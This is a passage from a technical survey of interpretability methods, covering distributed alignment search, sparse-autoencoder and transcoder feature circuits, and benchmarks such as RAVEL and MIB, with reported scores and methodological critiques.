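Evidence from runs in which no one alters the model's processing of the test prompt would be more convincing. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) repeated the price task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model from Meta, and tried to predict which prompts it would get wrong. They took the values of the variables DAS had found in a new prompt, copied them into prompts the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the outputs followed the algorithm. When they changed the currency symbol from dollars to lira, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Their test ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 86% of the time, while ranking by the model's own confidence did so at most 63% of the time.

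This suggests that the variables matter for the model's ordinary answers. But the result fell to 62% when they scored token probabilities instead of parsing the answer. Some variables in early layers also had high IIA but predicted errors poorly, perhaps because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

### Small subspaces in newer models

Boundless DAS has to train the full rotation because the boundaries could end up anywhere. When k is fixed in advance, the compact form of the swap requires training only 4,096 numbers per direction in Alpaca. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single direction throughout. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) trains an unconstrained matrix and, before each swap, keeps the directions perpendicular by applying a QR decomposition,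 a standard way of extracting perpendicular axes.

Very small subspaces are sometimes enough. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.883 with one direction, 0.967 with two and 1.000 with four. The floor, set by directions constructed by hand, is 0.583. When so few directions are needed, trying k = 1, 2 and 4 takes less work than learning the subspace's size.

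These DAS runs are on models no larger than about 8 billion parameters, close to the size of Alpaca. Researchers have swapped subspaces in much larger models, but they found those subspaces without DAS. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It finds subspaces with a form of canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions shared by several sets of activations and so doesn't require sending gradients back through the model.

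### Dividing the space without an algorithm

All the DAS results above depend on someone thinking of the right variable. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, train a rotation without any hypothesised algorithm or model outputs. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks and makes each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block:

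loss(R) = (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n min_{m≠n} ‖y_n^(s) − y_m^(s)‖

Here y_n^(s) is the part of the rotated activation R h_n that lies in block s, and N is the number of activations.

Many features exclude one another. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". Suppose that three such features lie in a plane and two others lie along a perpendicular axis. If one block is the plane, the activations projected onto it fall on three lines, so each point has close neighbours. A block that mixes one direction from the plane with the perpendicular axis combines unrelated features and spreads the points out. Small distances between neighbours indicate low entropy. Rotation does not change the entropy of the whole space, so reducing the entropy of the blocks makes them more independent of each other.

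The method also learns the block sizes. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started with blocks of 32 dimensions, regularly estimated how much information each pair of blocks shared, and merged pairs that shared too much.

They then ran five tests using GPT-2 circuits that earlier researchers had worked out. In one, GPT-2 completed a war's end date from a prompt that gave a starting year such as 1732. Replacing a block's values with those from a prompt with the year 1701 should affect the output mainly when that block holds the starting year. Replacing the values in one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of valid endings by 29.7 percentage points, while doing the same to any other block lowered it by at most 5.4.

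Huang and Hahn summarised the test results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if a single block accounts for almost all of the effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks built from clusters of SAE features and 0.21 for a random rotation. They chose the best of 24 training configurations using these same tests, and the others scored as low as 0.52.

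Larger models lack such detailed circuits to test against. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that falsely stated Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked for his field. The model could repeat "Literature" or recall "Physics". Qwen followed the prompt about 60% of the time. Replacing one 256-dimensional block with its value from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%. Changing only the first mention of the name should disrupt copying from the prompt, and using the same block's value from that run did not make "Physics" more common. A different, 64-dimensional block mattered only for copying. The blocks therefore separate copying from recall, although exactly what each contains is unclear.

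Training a partition took about two hours on an H100 GPU for one layer of GPT-2 Small and eight hours for one layer of either larger model. This is longer than it took to train a single Alpaca rotation, but the same partition works for every token and every variable. The effects of its blocks are also less likely to result from selection, because training doesn't use the output. But the blocks are coarse. If a true-or-false variable needs only one or two directions, its block would still contain at least 30 others. Huang and Hahn also could not interpret four of the 13 blocks they found in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small.

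## Facts about cities: masks over dictionary features compared with learned rotations

The features of a sparse autoencoder are finer units than Huang and Hahn's blocks, because each feature contributes a single direction. A trained mask determines which features to swap for a given variable, and several comparisons of such masks with DAS use facts about cities.

The facts come from a dataset introduced in *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). A language model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". Suppose we replace part of the model's state at "Paris" with the same part of its state from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part holds the continent and nothing else, the first answer becomes "Asia" and the second stays "French".

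### Training a mask

Mask training resembles DAS, except that the coordinates stay frozen and only the choice among them changes. With an SAE, it repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the base and source inputs and record the residual stream at the city's name, h_b and h_s.
2. Encode both with the frozen SAE, which gives two feature vectors, z_b and z_s.
3. Give each feature a gate between 0 and 1, and mix the two feature vectors according to the gates.
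4. Decode the mixture, then add back the part of h_b that the SAE failed to reconstruct.
5. Let the model finish its run on the base from this state, and adjust the gates to make the wanted answer slightly more probable.

After training, each gate is rounded to 0 or 1, so that every feature takes its value from either the base or the source. In symbols, with one trained number m_i per feature and a temperature T,

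g_i = σ(m_i / T)
z_i = (1 − g_i) z_b,i + g_i z_s,i
h_new = W_dec z + b_dec + (h_b − x̂_b)

where x̂_b is the SAE's reconstruction of h_b. The decoder is linear, so the last line simplifies to

h_new = h_b + Σ g_i (z_s,i − z_b,i) w_i

where w_i is the decoder direction of feature i. If every gate is closed, the model runs exactly as it would have without the SAE. This is only true because of the correction in step 4. Without it, the model continues from x̂_b even when nothing is swapped, and it may already have lost the fact in question.

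Training minimises

loss(m) = − log P(wanted answer | base input, h_new) + λ Σ g_i

The first term is the same as in DAS. The second is a sparsity penalty, without which a gate has no reason to close if its feature doesn't affect the answer. Huang and colleagues used such a penalty for masks over the entries of the residual stream, with no SAE, and found that a λ of about 0.001 worked best. (Their formula penalises m instead of the gates. Taken literally, that would pull every gate towards one half.)

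The temperature falls during training, as in Boundless DAS. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, lowered it linearly from 10 to 0.1 and described no sparsity penalty. An m_i of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.51 at a temperature of 10, 0.62 at 1 and 0.99 at 0.1. Every feature is therefore about half swapped at first, and rounding the gates changes very little by the end. Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.01 to one ten-millionth. At 0.01, an m_i of just 0.05 already gives a gate of 0.99, so their gates were close to on or off for most of training.

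A mask has much less freedom than a rotation. In the two-unit AND network, the variable V1 lies 20 degrees away from the first neuron. A mask over the neurons can swap neither, one or both, and none of these isolates V1. A dictionary with a direction close to 20 degrees would let a mask succeed, but the mask cannot turn a direction that is slightly off, whereas DAS can learn any direction. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 2 7B, choosing a 512-dimensional subspace means fitting about 1.8 million free parameters, while a mask over 16,384 features makes one yes-or-no choice per feature.

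### Changing one fact and keeping the others

RAVEL covers five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, with 23 attributes in total. The six attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To study Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept 800 cities and 90 prompt templates for which the model's answers were 97% correct. They swapped values at the last token of the city's name and gave each method two scores:

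- Cause is the share of swaps after which a question about the target attribute gets the source city's answer.
- Isolation is the share of swaps after which questions about the other attributes keep the base city's answer, averaged over those attributes.

The disentangle score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. A swap that changes nothing gets about 50, because its isolation score is near 100 and its cause score is near 0. A swap that transfers every fact perfectly also gets about 50, so a useful method has to score above 50.

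The table gives disentangle scores averaged over the five entity types. "Neurons" here means the individual entries of the residual stream, as it does in most of this literature.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

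Copying the whole state scores well below 50. For this method, the cause score counts how often a swap produces the source's answer, and the isolation score counts how often it produces the base's answer to the same questions. The two scores add up to 81 out of 100, so roughly a fifth of the swaps produced neither answer. The SAE did about as well as doing nothing. When the target was a new city's language, it scored 92 on isolation and only 5 on cause.

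But this comparison was unfair to dictionaries. Huang and colleagues trained small SAEs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type. They also chose the features with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute, whereas the neuron masks and DAS were trained on the results of swaps. A poor score could therefore come from the features or from how they were chosen.

### Multi-task DAS

Plain DAS trains only for cause. If its country subspace also carries the language and the continent, the loss does not rise. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version adds a term for each attribute that should stay the same:

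loss = L_cause + average of L_iso over the other attributes

L_iso is low when the model still gives the base city's answer to a question about one of those attributes. On the country attribute for new cities, adding L_iso raised the isolation score from 30 to 83 but lowered the cause score from 84 to 66. Over all six city attributes, it raised the disentangle score from 62.1 to 73.4. Neuron masks improved less with the same change, from 56.8 to 61.8.

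Even so, when multi-task DAS changed a city's country, it often changed the language too. Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating these two attributes, although language and continent could be separated. The cause may lie in the model. If later layers derive the language from the country, replacing the country should also change the language, and a method that isolated the two perfectly would misrepresent the computation. The same applies to country and continent, since a city's country almost always determines its continent. Huang and colleagues accept that some pairs may be inseparable, so the best possible score may be below 100.

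### Learning where to swap

Multi-task DAS still needs a researcher to pick the token. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to pick it. This transformer takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the internal states of the base and source runs. It then scores how well each base token matches each source token and pairs the best matches. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it might pair "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris".

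It also outputs a vector v, which adapts a trained set of directions R′ to the attribute:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

The matrix in brackets is a Householder transformation, a reflection that keeps the directions perpendicular. Because v depends on both runs as well as on the description, HyperDAS can use a slightly different subspace for every pair of inputs, which gives it much more freedom than DAS.

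On Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS had a disentangle score of 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS, and used about 2.4 times as much computation. These figures come from training a separate HyperDAS for each entity type. A single HyperDAS trained on all five types scored 80.7.

Sun and colleagues took several precautions to stop HyperDAS from exploiting this freedom. HyperDAS could have learned to make a real swap only when the base prompt asked about the target attribute, which would give high cause and isolation scores without locating anything, so they hid that part of the prompt from it. They also penalised pairing one source token with several base tokens. In a test on occupations, versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive penalty all reached about 94% when the pairings could be fractional. But the version with the excessive penalty blended all the hidden states together,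 and it failed completely once Sun and colleagues rounded the pairings to one-to-one matches.

For names of three tokens, HyperDAS usually read from the last token of the source city's name but wrote to the second-last token of the base city's. This is odd, because if a fact has a location, reading it and overwriting it should involve the same token. A version that treats base and source symmetrically scored only 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS, but most of the drop from the original version came from verbs. On cities alone, the symmetric version scored 83.9, the original 82.4 and multi-task DAS 66.9, so for cities the improvement over multi-task DAS doesn't depend on reading and writing in different places.

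### Open SAEs for GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed one source of unfairness by training masks on swaps for every set of coordinates. In GPT-2 Small, they studied two facts about each city, its country and its continent. They used neurons as the baseline and DAS as the upper reference, training the DAS rotation and mask together. Of the four SAEs, one came from OpenAI and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, one came from Joseph Bloom and has the standard design, and two came from Apollo Research and were also trained to preserve the model's final output.

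| Coordinates | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs | 54–59 | 52–57 | 44 | 39–40 |

Each column names the fact that the swap should change without changing the other. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that current SAEs struggle to match neurons and that none comes close to DAS.

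The tie between neurons and the best SAE looks less informative once the scores are broken down. At layer 1, the neuron mask for country changed the country correctly 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. The mask for continent preserved the country 97% of the time but changed the continent correctly only 48% of the time. If a little under half the pairs of cities share a continent, swapping the entire state for country and nothing for continent would give similar figures. The masks were close to that, swapping 89% of the neurons for country and 12% for continent. The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern of accuracies. The neurons and the SAE features may both have barely separated the two facts.

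The lower SAE scores partly measure damage from reconstruction. Chaudhary and Geiger's formulas leave out the correction in step 4, so the model has to answer from the SAE's approximation of its state. At layer 1, with nothing swapped, GPT-2 still gave 95% of the right answers from the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction but only about half from the Bloom SAE's, which is too few for any mask to do well. One of the Apollo figures is also hard to believe, because reconstruction left at most 1% of the answers intact at layer 1, yet swaps through the same SAE gave the right country more than 80% of the time.

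The test of DAS was easier here than in RAVEL. GPT-2 Small gives correct facts about few cities, and Chaudhary and Geiger kept the 40 whose names are a single token. They split all pairs of these cities at random into training and test sets, so almost every city in the test pairs also appeared in training. To change the country at layer 1, DAS swapped a subspace with 76% of the 768 dimensions. This subspace has about 107,000 free parameters and was trained on roughly 1,100 swaps. DAS's score of 94 shows that a subspace can separate the two facts for these 40 cities, but not how well it would work on other cities.

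The prompts may also have helped. Each one began with five worked examples, all about countries or all about continents, so GPT-2 could predict the question before it reached the city's name. Its state at the city token might then hold mainly the fact the question required. DAS could be separating two kinds of prompt rather than two facts stored in the same state.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

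Aaron Mueller and colleagues made a broader comparison in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025. In one of its two tracks, a submission consists of a reversible map from activations to features and a list of the features that hold a given causal variable, and it is scored by IIA. The researchers trained masks over neurons, SAE features and principal components (perpendicular axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them), and compared these with DAS and with copying the whole state.

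MIB includes RAVEL's questions about country, continent and language. Its multiple-choice task has questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. The task separates two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter the model outputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores on a private test set. The table gives some of these scores, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

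| Coordinates | Country, Gemma 2 2B | Country, Llama 3.1 8B | Option position, Llama 3.1 8B | Answer letter, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 57 (67) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Neuron mask | 53 (65) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| SAE mask | 49 (56) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Principal-component mask | 47 (53) | 48 (54) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
| Whole state | 49 (57) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

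DAS has the highest average on every RAVEL and multiple-choice variable, and SAE features never beat neurons on these variables. On continent and language, the SAE masks score 8 to 11 points lower than DAS on average. In the addition task, neuron masks slightly beat DAS on the carry variable in Gemma 2.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how one summarises the layers. For the answer letter, copying the whole state scores 100 at the best layer, presumably because the state by then contains little that matters except the answer. Any coordinates work at that layer, so DAS's lead in the average comes from other layers. The position of the correct option is a better test. At its best layer, the SAE mask scores 65, below the 68 for copying the whole state, and in Gemma 2 the gap is wider, at 65 against 77. Opening every gate should come close to copying the whole state, so either the SAE loses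 information that the model needs, or training failed to find good gates with only 110 examples.

### Newer dictionaries and more flexible maps

Better dictionaries may close some of the gap. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activations into regions, gives each region its own local directions, and trains masks over the result. On MIB's RAVEL questions, this method beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points, and it beat neuron masks in five of six cases. However, it learned its directions from MIB's training prompts, while general-purpose SAEs learn theirs from ordinary text. Its scores also come from the validation set, so they shouldn't be ranked with the private test scores.

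SAEs have improved, though it's hard to say by how much relative to DAS. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, trains on/off masks on RAVEL prompts and averages the cause and isolation scores. An SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.72 on this measure at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 0.70 for cause and 0.74 for isolation. A meaningful comparison would require running DAS on the same prompts and layer.

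One possible reason for SAEs' difficulties is that they divide concepts too finely. If a dictionary has a separate feature for each country instead of a few directions shared by all of them, a mask has to open a gate for every country, and training gives no reason to open the gate for a country missing from the training data. But *C²R* (2026) describes a training penalty that reduces both this splitting and cases where a specific feature fires in place of a general one. RAVEL scores stayed about the same as for an ordinary SAE, which is some evidence that splitting isn't the main problem, at least to the extent that the penalty reduced it.

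Variants of DAS made the largest recent gain. Arad and colleagues report a team's entry that adds a nonlinear function to the swap, either alone or as part of a small neural network. On Llama 3.1, both versions raised the average country score from 58 to 70 and the best layer's score from 64 to 78 or 79. They warn that such flexible maps can learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. This may be less of a concern here, because the version with a small network uses the network only during training. If the swap at test time is an ordinary rotation, then rotations this good already existed and plain DAS failed to find them.

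### Better coordinates or more freedom to fit

DAS usually scores highest in these comparisons, but it is also the least constrained method and, unlike an SAE, learns its directions from questions about cities. Chaudhary and Geiger therefore treat it as an upper reference.

The comparison with neuron masks is more evenly matched, because in RAVEL both methods learned from the same swaps and were tested on entities that neither had seen. A rotation that had only memorised its training cities should have lost its advantage on new ones, but it kept a lead of 4.3 points with the ordinary loss and 6.4 with the multi-task loss. This is reasonable evidence that the attributes lie along directions that mix many entries of the residual stream, which is unsurprising because the residual stream has no special axes. We learn little from it about dictionaries, because their directions mix entries too.

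Isolation makes the test stricter, because a direction that pushed the answer towards Japan whatever the question would lose points. When nothing before the city's name reveals the question, the model's state at that token is the same whether the question is about the country or the language. A swap there scores well only if it affects how later layers answer one question and not the others. A direction that met this condition might still not be one the model normally uses, and if it worked on the training cities it would probably work on new ones too.

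A RAVEL score is hard to interpret without a random subspace's score on the same prompts, which is a more useful baseline than zero. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trained a swap at every layer and at each token position that MIB defines, then scored the results with MIB's evaluator. On the multiple-choice tasks, the best position scored well through most of the network. On RAVEL, the best scores followed those of a random subspace at every depth. RAVEL training made only one pass through the data, so longer training might have helped.

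It is uncertain how much of DAS's lead would remain under such controls. In CausalGym, linear probes scored higher than DAS after an adjustment for performance on arbitrary tasks. The training objective can also produce a larger effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that a DAS direction for a city's language changed Llama 3.2 3B's output more than copying the whole state did.

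## Subject–verb agreement: circuits made of sparse-autoencoder and transcoder features

The masks and rotations described so far each locate one variable at one place in a model. A circuit also includes the steps before and after that variable and the connections between them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built graphs of whole circuits out of SAE features. Their method needs only pairs of prompts and a number that measures the behaviour, not a hypothesised algorithm.

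Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They used four types of sentence:

| Sentence type | Prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

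Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so "The parent" is paired with "The parents". The third type is harder than the first, because a plural noun can stand between a singular subject and its verb.

### Features and errors as nodes

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. With 32,768 features per SAE, this gives about 590,000 features at each token. The SAEs miss between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, so the method keeps the missing part as an error term:

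x = x̂ + ε

Replacing x with this sum leaves the model's computation unchanged but lets researchers change each feature separately. The nodes of the graph are the features and error terms at each token. Each feature node is a single number, and each error node is a vector with 512 entries.

A node matters if giving it its value from the source prompt changes the model's preference between the two verb forms. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every node, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from a slope:

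effect of node a ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_source − a_base)

Here m is the difference in log probability between the two verbs. If a feature rises from 0 to 3 and the slope of m is 0.8, the estimated effect is 2.4. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimates for every node. An estimate can be inaccurate when the slope changes between the two values, for instance when m is flat near the base value and rises later. The estimates were too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so the researchers averaged the slope over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. They then kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

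The effect of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d has one more factor:

effect of edge ≈ (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u_source − u_base)

The residual stream after one layer influences the stream after the next both directly and through the attention and MLP blocks in between. For edges between these two points in the stream, Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect influence.

### How much a small circuit preserves

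To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and let the model answer with what remained. If m(C) is the average of m under this treatment, m(M) its value for the whole model and m(∅) its value with every node averaged out, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the right verb scores higher than the wrong one by 3.5 in the whole model, 0.5 in the fully averaged model and 2 in the circuit. The faithfulness is then 0.5. Because the formula uses averages, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others can still have a faithfulness close to 1.

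A faithful circuit may also miss a second mechanism that does the same job. To test for one, researchers replace the circuit's activations with their averages and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. The resulting score, called completeness, is ideally 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without the circuit.

On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half of it. Replacing only a few of the circuit's features with their average values removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, whereas doing so with neurons took hundreds. These tests leave the first two of the six layers intact, because early features respond to particular words and the held-out sentences contain different ones.

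Comparing circuits by their number of nodes favours features, because an error node counts as one node despite having 512 entries. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any feature circuit could reach. The errors may carry information about agreement, or the model may work badly in general without them. The completeness test gives some support to the second explanation, because a model that kept all its error terms but lost a few features could no longer do the task.

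A circuit small enough for a person to read is less faithful. For agreement across a relative clause, the researchers raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, then labelled them by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and the circuit uses them to carry the subject's number to its end, where further features promote a particular verb form. This is a plausible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness is 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

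The features were more useful than neurons for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, its output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers examined the texts that activated each of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Removing these raised the match with profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. They could not repeat this with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, the match with profession reached only 75.5%.

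In all these comparisons, "neurons" are entries of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, not the neurons inside an MLP block.

### Edges with a fixed part

An edge between two SAE features describes one prompt, or an average over several, because the factor ∂d/∂u changes with the input when an MLP layer lies between them. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a second feature after the MLP layer. Patching on one sentence can show that this happens in that sentence, but not whether English surnames would also activate the second feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

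Transcoders make these questions easier because, in an edge between two of their features, only the earlier feature's activation depends on the input. If the fixed product of the two vectors is 0.5 and the earlier feature's activation is 4, the earlier feature adds 2 to the later feature's input, before the ReLU. A researcher can list the fixed products for every earlier feature and see which features could activate the later one on any input.

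The same separation works when an attention head carries the information from token s to token t:

contribution = (attention weight) × (activation at s) × (decoder vector · W_OVᵀ encoder vector)

W_OV, the head's matrix for moving information, is also fixed. The attention weight depends on the prompt, and this formula does not explain why the head attends where it does.

Dunefsky and colleagues build a circuit backwards from one feature. They keep the largest contributors to it, find the largest contributors to each of those, and merge the resulting paths. They can also compare a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which identifies it as a surname feature without running the model on any text.

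Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that several layers build up together appears as a chain of similar features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead trained a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, with z_k for the features of layer k,

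predicted MLP output of layer l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) z_k

Every pair of layers needs its own decoder matrix. Zhuo and colleagues trained such a transcoder for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and so 666 pairs. With 32,768 features per layer, the decoders contain about 89 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the model has.

The result for one prompt is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, an error node for each layer and token, and the output logit. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* states that these effects are exact if the attention weights and normalisation factors stay at their values for that prompt. The effects are therefore exact only for a version of the model that contains the transcoder and its errors and holds those values fixed. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, computes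 these graphs for any model with trained transcoders.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness score above, is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by how much each node matters to the output.

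On 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder had a completeness score of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62, so almost two fifths of the influence passes through at least one node that nobody can interpret. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. For example, five steps at 0.90 each would leave 0.59. This transcoder uses 360 active features per token and leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

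### Agreement with a word not yet written

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses attribution graphs with one transcoder per layer to study a harder kind of agreement in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb should be "is" because the word after it should be "1". "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after that should be "accountant".

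In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph for the second prompt contains features for "accountant" that activate features promoting "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested these paths by changing the features. On prompts where a model had correctly produced "an", setting the accountant-type features to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts where it had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. These changes had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and may not need such a mechanism.

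They then changed the same features while holding all the others fixed, and the effects were much weaker. This is good evidence for the graph's structure as well as its nodes. The accountant features act largely through the features for "an", as the edges indicate.

### Transcoders that skip steps

A trained transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs using a different mechanism than the layer does. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread illustrates this with a toy layer that computes absolute values using two neurons per input, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

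Cross-layer transcoders can leave out intermediate steps of a computation. Suppose that layer 1 computes A, layer 2 computes B from A, and layer 3 computes C from B. Following this chain takes three active features. But if B and C always accompany A, one feature for A can write the outputs of all three layers, and the penalty on active features favours this shortcut. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model that computes logical functions, the transcoder replaced circuits of several steps with sums of single-step ones, and the outputs still matched. It also reports early evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

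Zhuo and colleagues' results are at least compatible with this. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one feature per token is active on average, and features from earlier layers reconstruct part of that layer's output. This may summarize the computation efficiently, but it means that the number of steps in a cross-layer graph is poor evidence of the number of steps in the model. Per-layer transcoders are probably the safer choice for studying agreement across a clause, where the claim is that one group of features passes the subject's number to another.

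### Attribution scores and trained masks

All the feature circuits above use attribution scores to choose their nodes. Each score estimates the effect of changing one feature on its own, so this method can miss features that matter only in combination. If either of two features is enough to produce the right verb, changing only one has no effect, and both may get a score near zero.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured how much this matters when pruning cross-layer transcoder graphs. They scored each feature by its change between two prompts times the slope, summed over all the places it writes to, and kept the top K for each prompt. They then reconsidered features near the cut-off, using the interaction between a feature b and a feature c already in the circuit:

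synergy(b, c) = effect of both − effect of b − effect of c

A feature moved up the ranking if its typical synergy with eight sampled partners was positive. The table gives faithfulness on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names.

| Model and method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, attribution | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
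| Gemma-2-2B, attribution | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, with synergy | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Synergy helps a little in the smallest circuits and not at all in the largest. More importantly, scores are low, and even 200 features preserve only about half of the preference for the right name. Scores also vary widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.46 for Gemma at K = 200. Measuring each feature's effect by patching it alone worked worse than estimating it from slopes. On Llama, increasing the patching circuit from 50 to 200 features barely brought its next-token probabilities closer to the model's.

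Training a mask, as was done for the city facts, adjusts all the gates together instead of scoring each feature separately. If either of two features is enough on its own, the sparsity penalty tends to close one of their gates. The resulting circuit is small and faithful but fails the completeness test, so that test matters more for trained masks than for attribution methods. Training can also select a combination of features that happens to give the right output on the training prompts.

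Few researchers seem to have trained masks over dictionary features for a whole circuit. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, list methods that train gates on the connections between native components, one of which scales to the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. They argue that such methods would be impractical for SAE features because they need a gate for every possible edge, and two dictionaries of 32,768 features each have about a billion possible edges between them. Gating only the nodes would avoid this problem because it would need just one number per feature, and attribution could supply the edges afterwards.

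The closest example is a trained set of weights at a single site. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Averaging a model's activations at the arrows gives a vector that makes the model produce opposites even without examples. They wrote this vector as a sum of SAE features with weights θ and trained the weights to minimise

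loss(θ) = − log P(right answer) + λ‖θ‖₁

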